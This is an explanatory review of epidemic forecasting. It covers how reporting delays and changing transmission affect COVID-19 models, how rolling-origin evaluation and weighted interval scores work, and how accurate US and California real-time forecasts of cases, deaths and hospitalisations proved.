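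Smaller irregularities in the data also make forecasts worse. *Real-Time Epidemic Monitoring and Forecasting of H1N1-2009 Using Influenza-Like Illness* describes forecasting during Singapore's 2009 influenza pandemic. The forecasters did not expect clinic visits to depend so strongly on the day of the week, and their predictions suffered, especially from Sundays to Mondays. They gave weekends a separate reporting rate in July, but by mid-August it was clear that every day needed its own. Each extra rate is another parameter to estimate. Weekly totals avoid the problem but leave only eight or nine data points after two months.

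Late reports make the most recent counts too low, and those counts matter most to a forecast. If the latest week's count is only 80% complete, cases that doubled that week appear to have grown by 60%, and the estimated growth rate is 0.067 per day instead of 0.1.

Changes in access to tests can also look like changes in transmission. Fox and colleagues estimate that the share of Austin's infections that became reported cases rose from just under 25% in March 2020 to 70% in December. A steady rise over those nine months would add less than 0.004 per day to the apparent growth rate, too little to spoil a short forecast. But if a new testing site doubles the reported share within two weeks, a constant number of infections appears to grow at 0.05 per day. One institution can cause such a jump in a county's data, but is unlikely to do so in a state's. The University of Texas at Austin, for example,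 screened an average of 340 students and faculty a day in the 2020–21 academic year.

For these reasons, Fox and colleagues fitted their model to hospital data instead of cases. New admissions had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital six days later, while the best correlation for case counts was 0.72. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, a commentary on their work, attributes the weaker result for cases to changes in reporting and in how people sought care. Admissions are a good choice for a metropolitan area, but a county of 20,000 people may have only a few each week.

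### A transmission rate that keeps changing

Even with perfect reporting, a modeller could not fit one value of the transmission rate β to a long epidemic. Fox and colleagues estimate that Austin's reproduction number fell to 0.91 in early April 2020, after schools closed and the city told people to stay home. It rose to 1.7 in early June, after Texas reopened, and dropped to 0.65 by 19 July, after new restrictions.

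The model therefore lets the transmission rate, β, change every day. β depends on mobile-phone data about people's movements and on a random term that drifts over time. The effect of movement also has to vary, because people began taking more precautions when they went out. By mid-February 2021, the same amount of movement produced 62% less transmission than in early 2020.

A model whose transmission rate, β, can change daily can fit almost any past curve, but the past doesn't determine β's next value. *Accounting for uncertainty during a pandemic* notes that modellers have to allow for changing behaviour and reporting, but that doing so makes their models' parameters harder to identify from the data.

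Two explanations fit the county whose growth slowed to 0.08 per day after 500 reported cases, and they lead to very different forecasts. With an R0 of 2 and a quarter of infections reported, immunity explains the slowdown, and the county will eventually report about 4,000 cases. But if the health department were detecting every infection, a fall of about 8% in β would explain the slowdown equally well, and the county would eventually report about 15,000 cases if β stayed at its new level.

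Knowing when behaviour changed may not be enough to estimate a model's parameters reliably. Piazzola and colleagues simulated a lockdown that cut β from 0.28 to 0.10 on a known date, then fitted a model with exposed and dead compartments to simulated data that ran past the peak. Twenty fits from different starting guesses matched the data almost equally well but gave clearly different parameter values. When the researchers supplied the true incubation, recovery and death rates, their estimates of β before and after the lockdown became more consistent and accurate.

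### The case against compartmental forecasts

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues, 2024) uses the Austin model to argue that compartmental models are poor forecasters in general. The paper examines the model's forecasts from 246 dates between August 2020 and April 2022. The model tended to predict too many patients, particularly when hospitalisations were rising. Its 20-day forecasts of patients in hospital were on average about 43 too high when made while hospitalisations were falling, and 169 too high when made while they were rising. For intensive care, where the area had an estimated capacity of 200 COVID-19 patients, the errors were 15 and 74. The bias for deaths was weaker.

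Sudhakar and colleagues blame the model's structure, specifically its assumptions that people mix evenly and that nobody enters or leaves the population, and its crude treatment of the delay before an infected person becomes infectious. They extend their conclusion to all compartmental models built from differential equations, and recommend methods from economics, statistics and machine learning.

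The bias is a serious problem, because forecasters know at the time whether hospitalisations are rising and could have corrected for it once they had seen the pattern. The evidence about its cause is much weaker, because Sudhakar and colleagues did not rerun the model with any of the assumptions they criticise changed. The forecasts were also 20 to 30 hospital patients too high just one day ahead. Errors about the next day's transmission cannot explain this, because infection precedes admission by about 11 days on average. The fault may lie in the data or in how the model represents hospital stays.

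Sudhakar and colleagues also did not score any other model, so they cannot show that a different method would have done better. For the period up to February 2021, Fox and colleagues compared their compartmental model with a random walk, which is much like the hubs' baseline, and an automatically chosen autoregressive model. Typical errors were similar overall. The statistical models were very accurate in stable periods but missed rapid growth and decline, when the compartmental model did best. This was the modellers' own retrospective test, and it ended before the Delta and Omicron waves, which the 2024 critique includes.

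Fox and colleagues acknowledge the bias too. Their 95% prediction intervals for hospital patients contained 92.9% of outcomes one week ahead and 87.9% three weeks ahead, and the model missed the slowdowns before the peaks of July 2020 and January 2021. They suggest that the forecasts may have changed the outcome. As hospitals filled, the city tightened its rules and publicised the pessimistic forecasts, and the largest errors came shortly after it moved to its strictest alert stage. Adiga and colleagues likewise argue that a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to reduce cases. This could plausibly explain the errors at the two peaks, but not an error one day ahead. It is also hard to disprove, since anyone can claim that a forecast was too high because people acted on it.

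### Scenarios and unobserved quantities

In the worked example, both pairs of parameters give the same forecast for the first few weeks. Defenders of compartmental models can argue that a short forecast needs only the growth rate, so a poor estimate of R0 does little harm. But a statistical model can also extrapolate a growth rate, with fewer parameters, so this argument gives no reason to use compartments.

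*The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control* argues that modellers need compartments for scenarios with major changes in policy. This is a better defence, but poor identifiability is a bigger problem for that purpose. Suppose a policy cuts β by 40% in the county with early growth of 0.1 per day. If R0 was 1.5, growth falls to 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02 per day, and infections fall by 43% in four weeks. If R0 was 2, growth falls to 0.12 − 0.1 = 0.02 per day, and infections rise by 75%. The modeller cannot tell from the early case counts which will happen, and so needs an estimate of γ from another source.

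Compartmental models can also estimate quantities that nobody counts directly. Fox and colleagues estimated that 15.9% of Austin's population had caught COVID-19 by the end of February 2021, which was consistent with antibody surveys. However, the surveys covered Texas as a whole, and the researchers scaled the results to Austin, so the check was only partly local. The estimate also depends on published figures for how often infection leads to hospital admission.

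The best evidence for scenarios comes from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* finds that the hub's six-month projections lasted 22 weeks on average before a new variant or another change invalidated their assumptions. Until then, the ranges for the most plausible scenarios contained close to the intended share of outcomes. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that refused to publish long scenarios, arguing that nobody can meaningfully estimate their uncertainty and that policymakers struggle to tell a what-if experiment from a prediction. The hub's results are good evidence against the claim about uncertainty, at least for the US and its states, where it could combine several models. But a county modeller working alone would have to take the infectious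 period and probably the reporting fraction from studies of other places, and those values could affect the result more than anything in the county's own data.

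## How is a forecaster tested from many dates and at several horizons?

The critics of the Austin model left open whether a different method would have done better. To compare methods, researchers have every model forecast from the same dates with the same data, and score all the forecasts by the same rule. They usually do this with a rolling-origin evaluation, which uses past data to repeat a forecaster's weekly task. The forecast origin is the date of the forecast, and the horizon is the time from that date to the predicted week.

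### Moving the origin forward

A rolling-origin evaluation has six steps:

1. Choose a first origin, late enough to leave some earlier data for training.
2. Assemble the data that a forecaster would have had on that date, and fit the model to them.
3. Forecast every horizon, for example one, two, three and four weeks ahead, with a full set of quantiles.
4. Score each forecast against the value that the health authority later reported.
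5. Move the origin forward, usually by a week, and repeat from step 2 until the data run out.
6. Average the scores separately for each horizon.

The simpler alternative is a single split, which means training the model on all the data up to one date and forecasting the period after it. For one county, this gives only one forecast at each horizon, all from the same point in the epidemic. If that point is just after a peak, a model that always predicts a decline will look very accurate.

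Tashman's *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000), which later guides draw on, concludes that rolling origins (forecasting from a series of successive dates) and multiple test periods make a test more efficient and reliable. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir summarise two of the reasons in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022): a test needs enough forecasts at each horizon, and its result should not depend on one phase of the series. They accept that a single split between training and test data is quicker and suits competitions, where the organisers can keep the test data secret.

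Tashman also recommends refitting the model at every origin. Hewamalage and colleagues note that machine-learning users more often feed new data into the existing model and retrain it only occasionally. Either approach can be a fair test if the researcher updates the model as the forecaster would in practice. For example, if a forecaster retrains a model twice a year, the researcher should not refit it every week in the evaluation.

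*COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to an index of the coronavirus in US sewage, nationally and in four regions. The researchers used 133 weekly origins, from 5 March 2022 to 14 September 2024. At each origin, they fitted 11 models to the latest ten weeks of data and forecast the next four weeks. Each model therefore made 532 forecasts for each place, whereas a single split would have produced four.

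The wastewater study uses a sliding window of ten weeks, which drops the oldest week whenever a new one arrives. An expanding window keeps all the earlier data. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts, used an expanding window and reports that most practitioners prefer one, especially when the series is short. Epidemic forecasters have a reason to discard old data, since last year's pattern may reflect a different variant or different behavior. But a short window leaves little data for fitting a model, and the most complex single model in the wastewater study had seven parameters and only ten data points.

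Pooling data from many places can make up for a short training window. McDonald, Bien and colleagues used a window of only 21 days in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (2021), but they trained on 306 US hospital referral regions at once, which gave them 6,426 training examples. The drawback is that all the regions have to share one set of coefficients.

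### Scoring a range of outcomes

Because hubs collect quantiles, their organisers need a score that judges the whole range as well as the best estimate. Most now use the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) set out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It starts from the score of a single interval. Suppose an interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome, y, with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then

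IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. For a forecast with a median m and K intervals,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × IS over all the intervals] / (K + ½).

A lower score is better. After weighting, each interval adds α/2 times its width to the score, plus any distance by which the outcome fell outside it. Each unit of width therefore adds 0.025 for a 95% interval and 0.25 for a 50% interval.

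Suppose a model and the baseline both forecast a median of 100 cases for a county in a given week, and the county reports 200. The model's 50% interval was 80–120 and its 95% interval was 50–180. The baseline's intervals were 60–140 and 10–260.

| Contribution to the score | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Half the error of the median | 50 | 50 |
| Width of the 50% interval | 10 | 20 |
| Distance outside the 50% interval | 80 | 60 |
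| Width of the 95% interval | 3.25 | 6.25 |
| Distance outside the 95% interval | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 163.25 | 136.25 |
| WIS (total divided by 2.5) | 65.3 | 54.5 |

The baseline scores better than the model because its intervals were wider, even though its best estimate was just as wrong. In an ordinary week the model would have scored better, as it does for any outcome between 67 and 133, and its advantage is 5.2 points for outcomes between 80 and 120. In the one bad week it scores 10.8 points worse than the baseline, which cancels slightly more than two weeks with that 5.2-point advantage. Lopez and colleagues saw the same thing in real case forecasts, where the flat baseline outscored most teams during rises and falls only because its intervals were wider.

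WIS can also be computed for a single number with no range, in which case it equals the absolute error. A forecaster who had said "100" would have scored 100, much worse than either of these two.

WIS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the quantiles they believe. Some earlier scores were not proper. Until the 2018–19 season, FluSight used one that also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome, so forecasters could improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they did not believe.

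Proper scores can still disagree. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first has the better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its longer tail gives 190 slightly more probability. The second has the better WIS (88 against 104, where lower is better) because its quantiles are mostly closer to 190. The second would arguably have been more useful for planning hospital beds. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single bad miss has severe consequences.

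Evaluators usually report coverage alongside WIS. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's prediction intervals, which evaluators compare with the intervals' stated level. A forecaster's 95% intervals are too narrow if they contain only 70% of outcomes, and probably too wide if they contain every outcome over a long period. Coverage is easy to understand but a poor guide on its own. A forecaster could get exactly 95% coverage by giving an absurdly wide interval 19 times out of 20 and an absurdly narrow one the other time, but its WIS would be poor.

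### Relative WIS and missing forecasts

A WIS of 65 can be good or bad depending on how hard the week was to forecast, so evaluators divide a model's average WIS by the baseline's. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the baseline. In the worked case the ratio is 1.20, so the model did worse.

Missing forecasts complicate this. WIS tends to be lower when few people are ill, so, as *The influence of ensemble size and composition* explains, a forecaster who happens to submit mainly in quiet periods gets a flattering average. Hubs correct for this by comparing models in pairs, using only the forecasts that both submitted. For models i and m, let θ(i,m) be the average WIS of i divided by that of m on those shared forecasts. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, describe the next step, which is to take the geometric mean over all M models:

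θ(i) = [θ(i,1) × θ(i,2) × … × θ(i,M)]^(1/M).

Relative WIS is θ(i) divided by the baseline's own θ.

Suppose model A forecasts two quiet weeks and two weeks of a surge, while model B forecasts only the quiet ones.

| | WIS in each quiet week | WIS in each surge week | Plain average | Average divided by baseline's, same weeks | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 100 | 55 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
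| Model B | 12 | none | 12 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Baseline | 15 | 120 | 67.5 | 1 | 1 |

B looks more than four times as good as A on the plain average. Dividing by the baseline's score for the same weeks removes most of that apparent advantage but still leaves B slightly ahead, even though A was better in both weeks they shared. The pairwise method ranks A first because it includes a direct comparison of the two.

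No adjustment can show how well B would have forecast the surge. For example, the best-scoring team in the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its relative WIS doesn't measure how well it would have forecast that wave. Relative WIS also depends on which other models are included, so values from two evaluations are only roughly comparable.

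### Why scores are reported by horizon

Errors grow with the horizon. Suppose a county's cases stay at 100 a week, but the forecaster estimates that they are growing at 0.02 per day. The forecasts for the next four weeks are 115, 132, 152 and 175, and the fourth week accounts for 43% of the total error. Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at each horizon separately, partly because long-horizon scores vary more and can dominate an average.

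The best method can also change with the horizon, as it did in the wastewater study, where a single average over the four horizons would have hidden the change. At one and two weeks, the best forecasts mostly came from two statistical models, ARIMA (a kind of autoregression that can also work with week-to-week changes) and a smooth curve fitted to the ten weeks. At three and four weeks, the best was usually an equal-weight ensemble of three "sub-epidemic" models, each of which describes the data as one or two overlapping waves that grow and level off. For the national series, ARIMA had a WIS of 0.35 at one week against the ensemble's 0.38, and 0.61 at three weeks against the ensemble's 0.56. In the South, however, ARIMA was the best or nearly the best model at all four horizons.

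These differences are small, and the study's figures may not separate the horizons completely. Alhassan and colleagues report that the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90.98% of national outcomes at one week and 84.40% at four. The first figure is 121 out of 133. The second doesn't match any whole number out of 133, but it does match 449 out of 532, which is four times 133. This suggests that the score labelled "four weeks" pools all the forecasts from one to four weeks ahead. If so, coverage in the fourth week alone, which is the figure a hospital planning a month ahead would want, was only about 80%.

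### How much evidence 133 origins provide

A forecast made on 1 March for the next four weeks shares three of those weeks with the forecast made on 8 March. If cases unexpectedly surge in late March, both will miss it, and so will the next one or two weekly forecasts. Because of this overlap, even an ideal forecaster's four-week-ahead errors would be correlated from one week to the next. Neighbouring states also add little independent evidence, because the same wave usually reaches all of them.

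Correlation between weeks can greatly reduce the amount of evidence in a set of scores. Suppose the difference between two models' scores in one week has a correlation of 0.8 with the difference one week later, 0.64 with the difference two weeks later, and so on. Then 133 weekly scores give about as much evidence about the average difference as 15 independent ones. A researcher who treats the weekly scores as independent will find many "significant" differences that are due to luck in one or two waves.

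Forecasters commonly use the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether a difference in average scores is larger than chance would produce. Some versions allow for correlation over time within one series. But Bracher and colleagues point out that the test has no widely accepted extension for forecasts of many places, and that forecasting several horizons at once causes similar difficulties. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) notes that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, but that researchers often use it to compare models. A positive result means that one set of forecasts was better during the test period, but the model behind them may not be better in the next epidemic.

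McDonald and colleagues mostly avoided formal claims of significance and checked whether their conclusions held under several kinds of analysis. That seems sensible for epidemic data, because a model that leads by a similar margin in several separate waves has better support than one with a very small p-value from a single winter.

### Small areas and the logarithmic scale

WIS has the same units as the forecast, so a city counts for far more than a rural county in an average over places. If a forecaster predicts 1,000 cases in the city and 10 in the county, and the actual counts are twice as high, the errors are 1,000 and 10. The county's score hardly affects the average, although the forecaster was equally wrong about both places in relative terms.

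Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, suggest also scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. The city and the county then have the same error, ln 2, or about 0.69. This is close to scoring the relative error. If cases grow exponentially, the error on the log scale equals the error in the forecast growth rate times the forecast horizon.

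The log scale also treats overprediction and underprediction by the same factor equally. If the true outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 has an absolute error of 50 and a forecast of 200 has an absolute error of 100, but their errors on the log scale are equal. Log scoring therefore penalizes a model more for missing the start of a wave, and less for predicting continued growth after the peak, than scoring on the ordinary scale does. When Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub on the log scale, several changed rank, though the hub's ensemble stayed first.

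Zero has no logarithm, so researchers first add a small number, usually 1, to every forecast and outcome. The number they add changes how much small places affect the average error. If a village has a forecast of zero cases and reports one, adding 1 makes the error 0.69, as large as the error for a city whose cases were double the forecast. Adding 0.001 instead makes the village's error 6.9, ten times the city's. With a number that small, the smallest countries in the European data had the most influence on the average.

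White and León describe log-scale scoring as giving equal weight to places with small populations, but in Bosse and colleagues' data, small counts seem to get somewhat more than equal weight. They fitted a regression to two-week-ahead case forecasts for European countries. On the ordinary scale, it implies that the expected WIS is about 3,000 times as high for a median forecast of 100,000 cases as for a median of ten. On the log scale, it is about twice as high for the median of ten. This would be expected, because chance plays a greater part in small outbreaks.

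The best scale depends on the purpose. A state health department deciding where to send 500 nurses should use the ordinary scale, because absolute numbers matter for that decision. The log scale is better for judging whether a method works in small counties, but part of the score will then reflect random variation that no forecaster could have predicted. Bosse and colleagues recommend publishing both, which takes little extra work.

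### How a retrospective test can overstate accuracy

A researcher who tests a model on past data already has the outcomes, which can affect the result in several ways. The most common in public health is probably through revised data. Health departments correct their figures for weeks or months, so today's database may show a different number for last October than forecasters saw at the time. The data as they stood on a given date are called that date's vintage.

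McDonald and colleagues measured how much this matters. They forecast COVID-19 case rates 7 to 21 days ahead from every day between 9 June and 31 December 2020, with a simple autoregression that used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They also tried adding each of five other indicators, such as the share of doctors' visits for COVID-like symptoms. For almost all of the data, they trained each model only on what was available on the forecast date. They then repeated the forecasts with the final, revised data.

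Using the final data instead of the data available at the time made forecasts look up to 10% better in average weighted interval score (WIS). That error is large because, on the earlier data, the models beat a flat baseline by about 20% at best, and by only about 10% at the longest horizons. A model with no real advantage at three weeks could therefore appear to have one.

Revised data also changed which model looked best. Two of the indicators measured visits for COVID-like illness, each from a different set of insurance claims. With final data, both improved on the plain autoregression by about the same amount. With vintage data, one still helped, but the other added almost nothing because its values changed much more after they were first published. A health department that compared the two using final data could easily have chosen the less useful one.

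McDonald and colleagues made one exception to their own rule, for Google's data on searches about loss of smell or taste. Google did not publish these data until September 2020, and for the rest of that year they arrived at least a week late. The researchers used the final values as if they had been available immediately, reasoning that the delay was avoidable and the figures would not have been revised. The Google indicator was also the only one that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising. That improvement may be genuine, but forecasters could not have achieved it with the data as Google supplied them in 2020.

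The wastewater study has the same weakness throughout. Alhassan and colleagues took the whole series from a single data release of 26 October 2024. They fitted each model only to weeks up to its forecast origin, but the values for those weeks may already have included corrections made months later. They acknowledge that their design does not capture data revisions and reporting delays.

Revisions affect a hub's evaluation differently because the teams forecast from the data available at the time, so later revisions can change only the outcomes used for scoring. Lopez and colleagues found that 17% of the weekly state counts in their sample included at least one day that the authorities later revised, but excluding those weeks left the results essentially unchanged. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* dropped forecasts for any week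 in which a later release changed the data by more than 5%, and for the week after. This is fair to the competing models, but it makes the task easier than a health department's, since nobody knows in advance which figures will be corrected.

Information from the future can also enter through the training examples. If a model learns to predict cases four weeks ahead from the current week's count, the most recent complete example on 1 March pairs the count from the start of February with the count from the start of March. An example that starts in mid-February has its target in mid-March, which is part of the period the model is supposed to forecast. Such examples are easy to include by mistake because their inputs all predate the forecast origin. Once they are excluded, ten weeks of data yield only six usable examples at this horizon.

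Hewamalage and colleagues call such errors data leakage and list several less obvious forms. One is smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it. For example, a seven-day average centred on the origin includes data from the three days after it. Another is training a model on many series when some run later than the one it is forecasting. If a researcher holds back one county for testing but trains on its neighbours throughout the same wave, the model can learn from them when the wave will come. Randomly shuffling the data, which is standard elsewhere in machine learning, can have a similar effect, since the training set may include the weeks on both sides of the week to be predicted.

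A newer problem is that models trained on very large collections of text may already have learned the outcomes they are tested on. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls this parametric leakage and notes that cleaning the test data cannot remove it. A language model trained in 2024 was probably trained on text about the Omicron wave, whatever cut-off date the researcher gives it. The safest remedy is to have it forecast weeks that have not happened yet.

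Tuning on the test period is harder to detect, since the published paper may show only the final version of the model. Suppose a researcher tries twenty equally good settings, and luck moves each one's average score by about 5%, independently of the others. The best of the twenty will look about 9% better than it is. *Out-Of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* warns that even trying one training-window length after another can amount to data snooping. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing all the settings on earlier seasons and running the final test once. They can also publish their evaluation plan beforehand, as *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* did.

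Finally, a model can look good because it is compared with a weak baseline. Alhassan and colleagues report that their best ensemble's average absolute error for the national series was 40% to 46% lower than their baseline's. That baseline was a straight line fitted to the latest ten weeks, which does badly whenever a wave turns. If the ten weekly values are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20, the line predicts 43 for the next week, while a flat baseline, which repeats the latest value, predicts 20. The comparison with ARIMA is more informative. The ensemble's national WIS was 8% lower than ARIMA's at three weeks and 9% higher at one week.

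Charts can mislead in a similar way. A flat one-week-ahead forecast, redrawn every week, produces a copy of the true curve shifted one week to the right. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this looks impressive because readers judge the horizontal gap between the curves, but the error is the vertical gap. During a steep rise, the vertical gap can be very large.

The EPIFORGE guidelines (*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*) recommend comparing forecasts with a benchmark and justifying the choice. The German and Polish study used three baselines of varying complexity. McDonald and colleagues found that their plain autoregression, which had three inputs and used no epidemiological knowledge, was competitive with many of the leading models in the US hub. A more complicated model for the same job, such as a neural network, should therefore have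 to outperform this autoregression as well as a flat-line forecast.

Forecasts that teams submit to a hub before the outcome occurs avoid most of these problems, but not poor baselines. However, teams skip weeks and change their methods, and Lopez and colleagues could not tell which features of the better models made them better. To find out whether one feature helps, a researcher has to run the same model with and without it from the same dates. In practice that means using past data, and it is worth the effort to recover the data as they stood on each date.

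## How accurate were real-time COVID-19 forecasts for states and counties?

Real-time forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the US were often poor. Most teams' state-level case forecasts did worse than the flat baseline, and their prediction ranges were far too narrow when cases were rising fast. Forecasts of deaths were much better. The hub's ensemble beat the baseline for both cases and deaths, but it also failed during surges.

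### Case forecasts for the states and the nation

The largest evaluation, by Lopez and colleagues, scored the case forecasts that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected from 28 July 2020 to 21 December 2021. In that time, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million forecasts, counting each place, date and horizon separately. To be included, a team had to supply every required quantile at all four weekly horizons in at least half of the weeks. It also had to cover at least 50 states and territories, or at least 75% of counties. These rules left 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, 97% of them for counties.

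Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for the states, compared with 11 nationally. The state results contradict the summary in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts beat the baseline. Only two models, the hub's median ensemble and LNQ-ens1, did at least as well as the baseline in every state.

Most teams were also overconfident. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. The worst model's intervals contained 23%. The 50% intervals should have contained half the outcomes, but no team's contained more than 36% at any scale.

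### Smaller counties

Lopez and colleagues split the counties by population into five equal groups, from those with fewer than about 8,900 residents to those with more than about 93,000. They expected small counties to look easy to forecast because they often report few or no cases, so a single average over all counties could have been misleading.

Eleven sets of forecasts covered the nation, the states and the counties. Most had a worse relative weighted interval score (WIS) in smaller places. LANL-GrowthRate, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, beat the baseline nationally and for the states but not in the smaller counties. Three teams showed the opposite pattern. The ensemble's relative WIS was about the same at every scale and always below 1, which means it beat the baseline.

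The researchers think the decline probably reflects the greater role of chance in small populations. That can't be the whole explanation, because chance affects the baseline too. Suppose a county's underlying level of infection is constant, and its weekly count varies only by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 cases. Three simple forecasts of next week's count would then have these typical errors:

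| Forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Average of many past weeks | 10 |
| Last week's count (the baseline) | 14 |
| Straight line through the last two weeks | 24 |

Averaging past weeks easily beats the baseline in such a county, while following the latest trend does much worse. A model that loses to the baseline in small counties has therefore probably treated random changes as trends or given ranges too narrow for small counts. Forecasters can at least partly correct both faults.

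Lopez and colleagues recommend that models account for chance explicitly and make better use of data from neighbouring counties and the nearest city. They found that neighbouring states tended to have similar scores, which may mean the models neglected spread between places. But neighbours also tend to share waves, which could produce the same pattern.

### Surges and CDC's decision to stop

Lopez and colleagues used estimates of Rt to label each week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir (the low point between waves), then compared performance across these phases. Most teams did worst in increasing phases and second worst in decreasing ones. They generally predicted too few cases when cases were rising and too many when cases were falling. When a team was confident that cases would rise, the week it was forecasting most often turned out to be a peak. Many teams had evidently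 recognised the wave but predicted that its growth would last longer than it did.

The forecasts' 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the reported case counts as cases grew in the winter wave of 2020, and again in the Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals contained the counts for fewer than half of the states and territories.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the teams' overconfidence because the researchers identified the growth phases afterwards. Weeks chosen because cases rose will include most of the weeks when cases were unexpectedly high, so even an ideal forecaster's 95% intervals would contain less than 95% of outcomes in those weeks. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, raise the related problem that a test restricted to turning points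 may reward a model that constantly predicts dramatic changes. But most teams were still overconfident, because their coverage was also too low over the whole period.

In response, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub limited its official ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead from 27 September 2021, according to its change log. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts that December, as Omicron spread. In the last set it published, the ensemble had its worst average weighted interval score (WIS) so far at every geographic scale, and in most places the reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at all four horizons. The hub continued to collect case forecasts until February 2023.

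### The best-scoring model

LNQ-ens1 outperformed every other model, including the hub's ensemble, on most measures. Its team combined three machine-learning models and chose their weights by hand each week, based on their performance the week before. LNQ-ens1's performance is the best result for machine learning in the hub's case forecasts, but it is hard to know which part of the method explains it.

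Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage came from one of the three models, a particular dataset, the manual weighting or something else. Combining models probably helped, but several other ensembles did worse. The hub also tried choosing and weighting models automatically by their recent scores, but did no better than the simple median. The people setting the weights may have noticed problems that a formula would have missed. If so, another team could not reproduce the result just by running the same three models.

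LNQ-ens1's record is also incomplete, because the team took part for only about two-thirds of the period and left in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Unlike relative WIS, coverage is not adjusted for missing weeks, so the ensemble's figure includes its failures in the Delta and Omicron waves, while LNQ-ens1's figure covers neither wave.

The researchers could not attribute skill to any type of model either. Teams described their methods briefly and in varying detail, and the effect of a model's type could not be separated from the effects of its team's choice of data and handling of reporting errors. Besides LNQ-ens1 and the ensemble, four models of different types beat the baseline both nationally and for the states. For example, Microsoft's used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), while Columbia University's was a metapopulation model.

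The hub also hardly tested mechanistic models' ability to take a change in behaviour as an input, because only three of the 26 models, including Columbia's, assumed that social distancing or similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Why forecasts of deaths were better

Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models of weekly deaths from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The hub's ensemble had a relative WIS of 0.61 for the states, and its 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. The best single-team model, UMass-MechBayes, had a relative WIS of 0.63, and its intervals contained 93%. It is a compartmental model fitted by Bayesian methods, so such models can be among the best short-term forecasters when the target suits them. The other leading models included both mechanistic and largely statistical ones.

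| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation period | July 2020 to December 2021 | April 2020 to October 2021 |
| Models that beat the baseline for the states | 7 of 22 | 18 of 28 |
| Longest horizon of the official ensemble after September 2021 | 1 week | 4 weeks |

Deaths are easier to predict than cases because reported cases give an early signal of them, and 24 of the 28 models used case data. If 1% of people with reported cases die, about three weeks after the report, then 10,000 cases this week imply about 100 deaths three weeks from now. Most of the people who will die that week are already infected, so a change in behaviour tomorrow would hardly affect the number. Routine surveillance data had no comparable early signal for cases.

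The results by horizon fit this explanation. Eleven models had a better average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The baseline's average WIS roughly doubled between those horizons, from 35.8 to 70.1, while the best score at each horizon rose only from 24.9 to 39.9. Unlike the baseline, a model that uses case data can predict a rise in deaths over the next month.

Even so, the death forecasts had some of the same faults as the case forecasts. In sharp waves, the models tended to predict too few deaths during the rise and too many during the decline. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in waves in North Dakota and Florida. Its advantage was also small in states with few deaths, with a relative WIS of about 0.9 in Vermont, compared with 0.4 in New York.

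The two evaluations may differ partly because the one for deaths ended before Omicron. Deaths are also less useful to forecast because they lag far behind infection.

### Hospital forecasts in California counties

Many local planners care more about hospital demand than case counts, but the hub collected hospital forecasts only for states and the nation. California's health department gathered its own set of county forecasts. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* (White, McCorvie and colleagues, 2023) compared how well they predicted the daily number of COVID-19 patients in hospital in 55 of the state's 58 counties from February 2021 to February 2022.

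Researchers compared four models, an ensemble that took the median of the available forecasts, and a baseline that used the average of the previous seven days. On forecasts for the same places and dates, two models beat the ensemble at 14 days. COVID NearTerm, an autoregressive statistical model, came first, and LEMMA, a compartmental (SEIR) model, came second. LEMMA had the best typical rank during the Omicron period, and COVID NearTerm had the best during the Alpha and Delta periods.

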